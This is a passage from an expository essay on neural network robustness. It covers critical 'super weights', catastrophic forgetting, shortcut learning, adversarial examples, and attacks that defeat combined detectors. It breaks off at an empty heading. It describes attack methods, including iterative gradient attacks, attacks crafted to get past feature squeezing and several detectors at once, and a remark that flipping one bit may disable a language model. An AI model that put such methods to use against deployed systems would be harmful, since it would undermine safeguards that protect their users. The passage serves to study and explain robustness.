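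This repair has limits. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. The prediction was often much worse right after the skip but had recovered by the final layer. In one model, TabPFN (2.5), the prediction typically did not recover when early layers were skipped. Morcos and colleagues had also found that early layers were the most sensitive.

Compensation makes deletion experiments harder to interpret, because a small drop in performance can mean either that the deleted component was unimportant or that another part of the network took over its role. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed a direction from all 80 layers of a language model at once, since later layers can restore a direction removed from only one. The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's normal activity. Morcos and colleagues found that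 fixing units at their average activity did more harm than setting them to zero, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these two methods as different doses of the same change.

### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. In Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, removing one made the output meaningless. Removing such a weight can multiply perplexity by about a thousand and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, lowered Llama-7B's accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

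Apple's *The Super Weight* describes how a model can depend on a single weight in an early layer. The weight produces an enormous activation, which the running total carries unchanged through the later layers, whatever the prompt. This activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the" and "of". Without it, those words displace the meaningful ones. All later layers depend on this activation, so losing the weight makes the model fail on every input.

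Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were picking the next word at random from 42,000. Yet its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73% to 60.5%, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed most of the damage. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

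Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) points out that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, so those models may have critical weights that the test missed.

Models differ in how much they depend on one component. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, in which one channel (a single position in the layers' activity) was up to five times as active as the next most active one. Removing it made the model repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, where no channel dominated, removing the most active one only slightly reduced accuracy. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also reports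 a concentration, in models that send each word to a few of many specialised subnetworks, where a very small number of those subnetworks play a pivotal role.

Random damage would rarely reveal any of this. Suppose a model has one critical weight, and an engineer deletes a random 10% of all its weights. The critical weight survives nine times out of ten, so the model usually still works if the other losses do little harm. The average performance of many damaged copies would therefore fall gradually, in proportion to the share of weights deleted, even though each copy was either nearly intact or useless.

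Deliberately chosen damage can be far more or far less harmful than random damage. Engineers who compress models look for parts that matter little to the model's performance. An attacker with access to a model's stored data could look for the parts that matter most, and *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) suggests that changing a single bit may be enough to disable a language model.

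### New learning that erases old learning

Training can itself damage a network. In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involved adding one, and then 17 that involved adding two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds, it was 1%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. People also forget some old material when they learn new material, but usually gradually.

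French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, traced the problem to overlap between distributed codes. If two memories activate the same units, they depend on the same weights, so adjusting those weights for one memory alters the other. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activity for each unit and averaging over the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), for example, have an overlap of

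(0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3

French trained a network with eight middle units on eleven associations, and then on a single new one. When tested on one of the original eleven, the network did very badly and needed an average of 330 rounds of training to relearn that association.

French then changed the training to reduce the overlap. For each pattern, the method picked the k most active middle units and adjusted every unit's activity a as follows:

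new a = a + α(1 − a) for the k most active units

new a = a − αa for all the others

With α set to 0.2, the method gradually concentrated each memory in a few units. Relearning took 81 rounds with k = 1 and 53 with k = 2. The benefit shrank at k = 3 and almost disappeared at k = 4. The method works because training hardly changes the weights of a nearly inactive unit, so a new memory confined to two units leaves most of the old weights almost unchanged.

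This remedy makes the representation less distributed. French expected the network to generalise less well as a result, because it would apply less of its knowledge to each new input. A look-up table, the extreme case, never overwrites one entry with another but can't answer a question that isn't in it. In Li and colleagues' proof about attacks on clustered data, the more local solution was also the more robust one.

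Forgetting and graceful degradation both occur because each unit serves many memories. Deleting a unit removes a small part of each memory. Training on a new task shifts many weights at once in directions that suit that task, and the effects on an old memory can add up. The choice of weights matters in training too. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights, in the type of layer that contains most of the large ones, raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

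### Losing units and losing a cue

Deletion experiments remove units but leave the evidence in the input intact. Morcos and colleagues tested their networks on images from the same source as the training images and left the effect of a different source to future research. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* used new collections of photographs, but trained a new classifier for each one, which could learn whatever cues worked there. A network in use is not retrained this way when conditions change.

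Two hypothetical bobcat detectors each have 1,001 units that vote on the answer. Each unit is right 60% of the time, and the units' errors are independent. In one detector, all the units respond to the animal's coat. In the other, 501 respond to the coat and 500 to the outline. If an engineer deletes 900 units at random from either detector, the majority vote of the remaining 101 is still right about 98% of the time, so the experiment does not distinguish the two.

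Suppose both detectors are undamaged, but an infrared camera makes the coat uninformative, so each coat unit is right only half the time. The detector that uses only the coat can then only guess, while the one that also uses the outline is still right more than 99% of the time. If the camera instead makes the coat misleading, so each coat unit is right only 40% of the time, the coat-only detector is wrong on almost every image and the other is wrong on about half.

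## Training experiments with planted misleading cues

Researchers can use planted cues to test whether a bobcat detector relies on the coat alone or on the outline as well, which deleting units can't reveal. They plant a cue that predicts the label in the training data, then remove or reverse it in the test data and leave everything else unchanged. A network that uses many cues should lose a little accuracy, while one that depends on the planted cue will fail wherever that cue is missing or wrong.

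*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added a three-pixel line to the upper left corner of 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. The line represented a marker in the corner of an X-ray. In one test set, every image had the line in the other class's colour. A second cue, a faint noise pattern across the whole image, represented subtle distortion from a camera lens.

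### One simple cue and 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images with two cues, each nearly enough on its own to identify the class. (This is not the Shah who debated Wentworth.) Every image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a small photograph in its bottom half. One class showed a 0 above a car, and the other showed a 1 above a truck.

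To find out which half the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the digits scrambled the networks' scores, but shuffling the photographs changed neither their scores nor their confidence. All four designs behaved this way, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The simplest cues separate the classes with a single cut-off. With more complex cues, the classes alternate in bands, and five bands need four cut-offs. In one artificial data set, the label could be read from one simple cue or from any of 249 complex ones. A network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple cue, so its accuracy fell to chance when that cue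 stopped being informative.

Networks still relied on the simple cue in another data set, where it could be right only 95% of the time and each complex cue was always right. Networks of six sizes scored 94–95% on new data and did not use the complex cues, though networks trained without the simple cue reached 100%. The networks trained with the simple cue scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to it instead of learning the complex cues.

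Spreading the decision over many cues would have helped here. Each of Shah and colleagues' cues is reliable and hard to disturb, unlike the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Ignoring constant factors, a classifier that averaged 50 of these cues would withstand changes about seven times (√50) as large as a classifier that used only one could. Pooling several separately trained networks didn't achieve this, because they all relied on the same simplest cue.

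### Texture against shape

Ordinary photographs already contain several cues, so an experimenter can make them conflict without planting a new one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture with the surface of another to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They started with pictures of objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the networks could use either cue on its own.

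When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015. These figures exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

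The networks had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which texture predicted the class well. Even a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's score fell to 10%. ResNet-50, trained on the repainted images, chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled almost every distortion they tried, except blur, better than the ordinary version did, although it had trained on none of them. The same design can therefore learn to use either texture or shape, depending on its training data.

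### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

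A standard ResNet-50 was right on 97.3% of test images on average but on only 60.0% of the worst group. Other researchers have reported worst-group accuracies from 57% to 75% for ordinary training. The gap also appeared in two natural data sets. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few blond people were men, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

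The Waterbirds network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 unusual ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could memorise the unusual images, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

They also trained networks to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. Without stronger limits on memorising, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and did not improve on the celebrity photographs, because a network that already fits every training image has little error left to reduce in any group.

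### How one cue starves the others

The fading of that signal also helps explain why networks neglect spare cues. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let m be the label times the score, so that m is positive when the answer is right. Training usually minimises

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss pushes m upwards with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 0, before the network has learned anything, the force is 0.5. At m = 5, it is about 0.007, or roughly 75 times weaker. All the cues in an example share this force, so a cue that quickly raises m weakens it for the others.

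Suppose a score depends on two perfectly reliable cues, x₁ = ay and x₂ = y, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes the first weight a times as much as the second. A cue's contribution to m is its weight times its size, so the first cue always contributes a² times as much as the second. If training stops when m reaches 5, the contributions are as follows.

| Strength of first cue, a | First cue contributes | Second cue contributes | m if the first cue reverses |
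|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.05 | −4.9 |

The second cue is the same in every row, but the network learns less from it as the first cue grows stronger. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines gradient starvation as this effect, in which strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's response to another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described common features hindering the learning of rarer ones.

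*Gradient Starvation* proves the effect for very wide networks with two classes and two linked features, and illustrates it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout and several other standard techniques made no difference.

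Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores did help. The score penalty stops the strong cue from pushing m ever higher, and in the theory it makes the learning of each feature independent of the others. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue remains reliable, because neglecting the weaker cues keeps the network from fitting noise.

Starvation is weakest on examples where the dominant cue predicts the wrong label, because m stays low there. A network could therefore learn other cues from a few such exceptions in the training data. Shah and colleagues' results with a 95% cue show that this doesn't always happen, because a network can memorise the exceptions instead.

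### When a reliable cue is available

These explanations apply when the misleading cue is simpler or stronger than the reliable one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why a network would use a misleading cue when the reliable one is always right and just as simple. An example is telling cows from camels by their shape when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

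In the simplest version, shape and background each take only two values. The linear classifier with the widest margin then ignores the background, however strongly it correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why real training behaves differently.

One is geometric. Real animals vary in shape, and the more examples a classifier must separate by shape alone, the larger the weights it needs, probably because bigger collections contain harder cases. The widest margin corresponds to the smallest weights. A classifier can save on weights by letting the background handle the majority and learning just enough about shape to correct the few animals in unusual places. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for that minority, divided by the size needed for every animal. If the background takes the values +1 and −1 and the margin is 1, the weight w on the background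 satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by 2w, or at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify the animals closest to the boundary. When r is 0.9, unusual settings are nearly as common as usual ones, so w is at most 0.11.

The other reason is statistical, and it applies even in the two-value version. At the start of training, every example has an equally strong effect on the weights. If 95% of the animals are in their usual setting, the background's weight initially grows 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as fast as the weight for shape. Later steps should remove the background's weight, but they are small because the loss is small by then. After t steps, the background's share of the decision shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

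To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on a set in which each image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They trained other networks on the same set after copying the matching images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copying images doesn't change the geometry, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

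### Features unrelated to the label

In another experiment, the cue was unrelated to the label. They drew a line in images of every class and made it brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. The network's accuracy fell by roughly 27% or more.

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that ordinary training can produce such failures. In their model, each input combines core features, which determine the label, with background features that are independent of it. The network has one layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative.

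1. Early in training, each of many units comes to respond almost only to one class.
2. An example changes a unit's weights only if the unit is active. Examples of the unit's own class push its weights towards every feature they contain, including the background.
3. Examples of the other class would push the background weights back by the same amount, but the unit is silent for them, so nothing cancels the first push.
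4. The unit ends up responding to a mixture of core and background features.

Suppose a background feature has an average value of 0.5 in both classes. In a linear network, the two classes push a unit's weight on this feature equally in opposite directions, so the net push is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the ReLU network, a unit outputs almost nothing for one class, so the net push is close to 0.5 − 0 and the unit absorbs the feature. The network's error on familiar inputs is still close to zero. But if the background feature turns negative at test time, it lowers the total input of every unit that absorbed it. Some of these units then output zero and stop transmitting their core features too. Because training made many units depend on the same background feature, a change in it can disable many of them at once, even though the core features in the input are independent and unchanged.

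To look for a related failure in large networks, Zhang and colleagues trained "student" networks to copy the internal representations of more robust "teachers" such as CLIP. The students matched their teachers on familiar data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, though, they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did worse still on wildlife camera photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading correlations can't explain the remaining gap, since teacher and student should inherit them equally. However, the students had copied their teachers only on the training images, so other kinds of error could also contribute, and the evidence for contamination in deep networks is more indirect than the proof.

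### Learned but not used

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the neglected cues. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even for a network that had never seen a bird in the "wrong" setting, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. On Waterbirds, the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the evidence from the bird is still present even when the background outweighs it.

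If so, changing the weights in the last layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer, on a small set of images in which all groups were equally common. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining.

| Data set | Misleading cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
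| Contradiction between sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

This is the strongest evidence for the argument from many features, because it confirms that training picks up more cues than the decision needs. But the argument's second step, that the spare features will keep the score on the correct side, fails. The spare features did this only after someone who knew which cue was misleading had gathered balanced examples and retrained the last layer.

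The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet and might have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the complex cue when it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a vehicle. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered the vehicle cue almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, so the 1% of exceptions was enough for the network to learn the cue, though not to use it properly.

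Retraining the last layer was also less effective at reducing reliance on texture. It raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% after training the whole network on repainted images. The results of last-layer retraining don't contradict the proof about contamination. Balanced examples can teach the last layer to discount a familiar background, but they can't restore core features that an unfamiliar background has already suppressed in an earlier layer.

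### Removing one shortcut at a time

A network may depend on several shortcuts at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a set of images in which the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. They found that many methods for reducing reliance on one cue increased the errors caused by the other.

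Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Larger networks and those trained on more data usually lost less. Even CLIP, trained on captioned web images, was 12 to 16 percentage points better at recognising cartons when the watermark was present. Watermarked cartons also appear in a large web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

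Training on repainted images, which is meant to reduce texture bias, had a mixed effect on ResNet-50's use of the watermark shortcut. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points after this training, compared with 40 after ordinary training, which suggests that the model relied on it more. But the watermark lowered accuracy over all classes by 17.3 points after this training, compared with 26.7 after ordinary training.

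Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical account of the trade-off. In a simplified linear model, a cue that agrees with the label in a share p of training examples has a weight in the decision of

log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the car itself is a cue with p = 0.92, so its weight is 2.4, while the background and the object each have p = 0.95 and a weight of 2.9. For a car with a misleading background and a helpful object, the total is 2.4 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.4, and the network answers correctly. If an engineer then trains the network to ignore the object, the total falls to 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5, and the answer becomes wrong.

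The background's weight hasn't changed. The object had happened to cancel the background's error and no longer does. A wider gap after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining shortcut. When both cues mislead, the total improves from −3.4 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as engineers remove more shortcuts. They only need to remove enough for the reliable cue to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined.

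In simulations of the linear model, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy in 99.4% of cases. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on images with planted cues. It is less clear how shortcuts interact in less controlled settings. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, suggests that mixing strong and weak shortcuts may make a model rely less on the strong ones, but says the effect needs further study. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, also lists how shortcuts affect each other as an open problem.

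### Sentence structure as a shortcut in language models

Language models can use the grammatical form of a question as a cue to its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. In their main example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same structure.

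That example alone proves little, because a model may associate Paris with France whatever the sentence. Shaib and colleagues therefore planted the link themselves by training three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on 21,606 statements connecting pairs of things, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each subject area had its own template, whose wording didn't reveal the subject. At test time, the researchers put pairs from one area into another area's template.

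| Model size (parameters) | Usual template | Template from another subject | Usual template, key words replaced by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

Changing the template roughly halved accuracy, while reversing the meaning of key words hardly affected it. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. But the usual template wasn't sufficient on its own, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when random words filled it.

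Shaib and colleagues also tested models on existing tasks without planting cues. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets, moving from a familiar template to one from another subject lowered its accuracy from 85% to 48%, even though the prompts used synonyms of the original words. On a task about how two sentences relate, its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%. The much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81% on that second task, and its results on tweets were erratic. These tests are weaker evidence than the planted ones because the researchers didn't know exactly which templates each model had trained on. They inferred the familiar ones partly from how well the model did with them, which could itself create some of the gap in accuracy.

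### From planted cues to natural ones

Experimenters who plant a cue know what it is and how often it agrees with the label, which natural data leave uncertain. They can also reverse the cue without changing anything else. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is much easier to say which cue is simpler when one is a digit and the other a photograph than when they are the ears and fur of a cat.

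The experimenter's choices also affect the result. In the two-part images, a new last layer's ability to recover the vehicles depended on whether the planted cue was right 100% or 99% of the time. Natural cues seldom have a known accuracy, and they tend to overlap, whereas the background and the object in UrbanCars vary independently for a given type of car. Experiments with planted cues can therefore show that training can produce a network with one effective cue, but not how often this happens in practice.

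*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) cites a natural shortcut in a widely used photograph collection, where a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source and models used the tag to recognise horses. It adds that common methods of searching for shortcuts find only those a person can see, such as text, watermarks and patches of colour. In the carton experiment, Li and colleagues found a shortcut in real data and then planted it in the test images to measure its effect.

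That method works only for a shortcut someone has already noticed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same criticism of tests of repaired models. These tests confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, but not that it now uses meaningful cues. The model may have switched to a shortcut nobody has looked for.

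## Attacks on trained networks

Unlike an engineer testing for known shortcuts, an attacker doesn't need to know in advance what a network's weakness is. Given a copy of the network, the attacker can calculate how its error responds to each pixel and follow that slope to a mistake. The usual method repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues many times:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(slope of the error at x))

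Each step moves every value in the image x by α in the direction that raises the error. The clip function then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, so the image still looks the same to a person.

Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Many set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within this limit.

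### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks succeed because networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f(x) averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every image:

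average of [minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity as the training image in the last hidden layer of a network already trained to withstand attacks. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Because the robust network guided the adjustments, the new dataset contained mainly features that this network used. A new network trained on this dataset in the ordinary way did well on unaltered test photographs and kept some of its accuracy under attack. When an ordinary network guided the adjustments instead, the new network was still accurate on unaltered photographs but had almost no robustness. The training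 data therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes.

The second experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading.

1. The researchers picked a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a deer.
2. They altered the image very slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class.
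3. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, the collection now looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

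Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result from the fixed rule is more informative, because a network that learned the visible shapes would classify a clean photograph of a cat as a deer. To classify clean photographs of cats correctly, the new network had to learn something from the tiny alterations that is also present in ordinary photographs of cats.

These results are a problem for the argument from many features. The training data have the redundancy that argument requires, since they contain both visible and faint evidence and a network can learn to classify fairly well from either. Yet an attack that leaves a cat's shape intact and reverses only the faint evidence is enough to change an ordinary network's answer. As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the faint features are individually weak but numerous, and together they outweigh the shape.

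### Features or bugs?

The journal *Distill* published a set of responses in August 2019, and three of them tested whether the second experiment shows what it seems to show.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attack had put visible cues back into the images. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its link with the label, but the attack may push the feature by 0.1 towards its target class. Images labelled "cat" then average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a network could relearn the cue from this small difference. Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features. On clean photographs, it scored 23.5% when trained with the random labels, well above chance, but 6.8% when trained with the fixed rule, below chance. Goh concluded that the random-label result should be treated with caution and that non-robust features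 plausibly explain most of the fixed-rule result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version partly to rule out such leaks.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, with those wrong labels, classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits, and a new network trained on those labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace argued that the labels carry information about the network that produced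 them, so this sort of learning doesn't require the tiny alterations used in attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that one network was passing its features to another, and said this was their own hypothesis. If the attacks had exploited only meaningless quirks, the new network would have learned nothing that worked on clean photographs. The fixed rule also limits Wallace's objection, because it makes the label depend only on the image's original class, so any information about the first network has to come from the alterations.

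The third objection, from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, was that attacks can also exploit errors with no basis in the data. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for changes that would fool the original network f but not the extra ones, by minimising

error of f relative to the target class + average error of the other ten relative to the true class

The resulting attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. But a new network trained on them, with classes assigned by a fixed rule, gave only 2.5% of clean photographs the correct class. It gave 75.9% the class the rule had assigned, as one would expect if it had learned the visible shapes and ignored the alterations.

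Nakkiran also repeated the original experiment with standard attacks, and the result was less clear than the first report suggests. When the attack limited the change to each value, the new network gave 23.7% of clean photographs the correct class and 40.4% the class given by the rule, so the visible shapes had more influence than the faint patterns. When the attack limited the total size of the change, 33.2% got the correct class and 27.3% the rule's class.

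Another of Nakkiran's examples has no non-robust features. A network learns to tell black squares from white ones, using images with slightly noisy pixels and labels that are wrong a tenth of the time. If black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. After training continued until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image, because its decision boundary had bent around the wrongly labelled squares.

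Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs will not eliminate them all. By the end of the exchange in *Distill*, both sides agreed on the facts and there were two sources of error instead of one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

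### Why attacks transfer

An attack computed on one network often fools another network the attacker has never examined. In Nakkiran's tests, standard attacks made a freshly trained network of the same design choose the attacker's target class 52.1% of the time under the limit on each value, and 82.5% under the limit on total size. The specially built attacks did so only 0.8% and 1.7% of the time.

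Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to features the networks share. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. When they trained the same designs on ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50's attacks more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the fixed-rule images. Engstrom and colleagues found that Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

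In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis treats the transfer of attacks between networks as evidence against the idea that they exploit random flaws, because separate programs written in haste are unlikely to contain the same bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment weakens this argument, since their students made some of the same programming mistakes while working separately. Networks trained separately on similar photographs can likewise share weaknesses.

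A vote among several networks should stop attacks that exploit the quirks of just one, since an attack that transfers 0.8% of the time will rarely fool a majority. But voting may offer little protection against an attacker who targets all the networks together.

### Combining weak defences

The argument from many features predicts that a system will be hard to fool if its parts have different weaknesses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Example Defenses* on three defences, each made of several parts. Their attacker knew how each defence worked and searched for changes that would get past all its parts at once.

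One defence, feature squeezing, combines two filters. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system classifies the original image and both filtered versions, and flags the image as an attack if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling attacked digits from clean ones, against attackers who didn't know about the filters. He et al. fooled it on every digit they tried, though this took changes 23% larger than those needed to beat the colour filter alone. They also succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, where the three classifications differed less on average for attacked images than for the untouched originals.

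Another defence combined a general digit classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes that networks tend to confuse. Its designers reasoned that no attack could fool all of them together. Warren He and colleagues made the general classifier and every relevant specialist choose the same wrong digit for every image, using changes 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network.

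The last test used three detectors that different researchers developed separately. One checks the pixels for signs of an attack, one checks the activity of an inner layer, and one measures how typical the final hidden layer's activity is. The table shows how often an attack built to fool one detector also fooled the others.

| Attack aimed at | Fools pixel detector | Fools inner-layer detector | Fools typicality detector |
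|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Judging by the bottom row, the detectors fail somewhat separately. If the pixel and inner-layer detectors erred independently on those attacks, only about 4% would get past all three. But the attacker can search for images on which all three fail. Such images required changes of length 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network with no detectors, and people still could not see the changes.

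*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) later reported that a related defence, which gives each of several networks a differently transformed copy of the image, was also less robust than expected against attacks that took it into account.

### A vote among the layers

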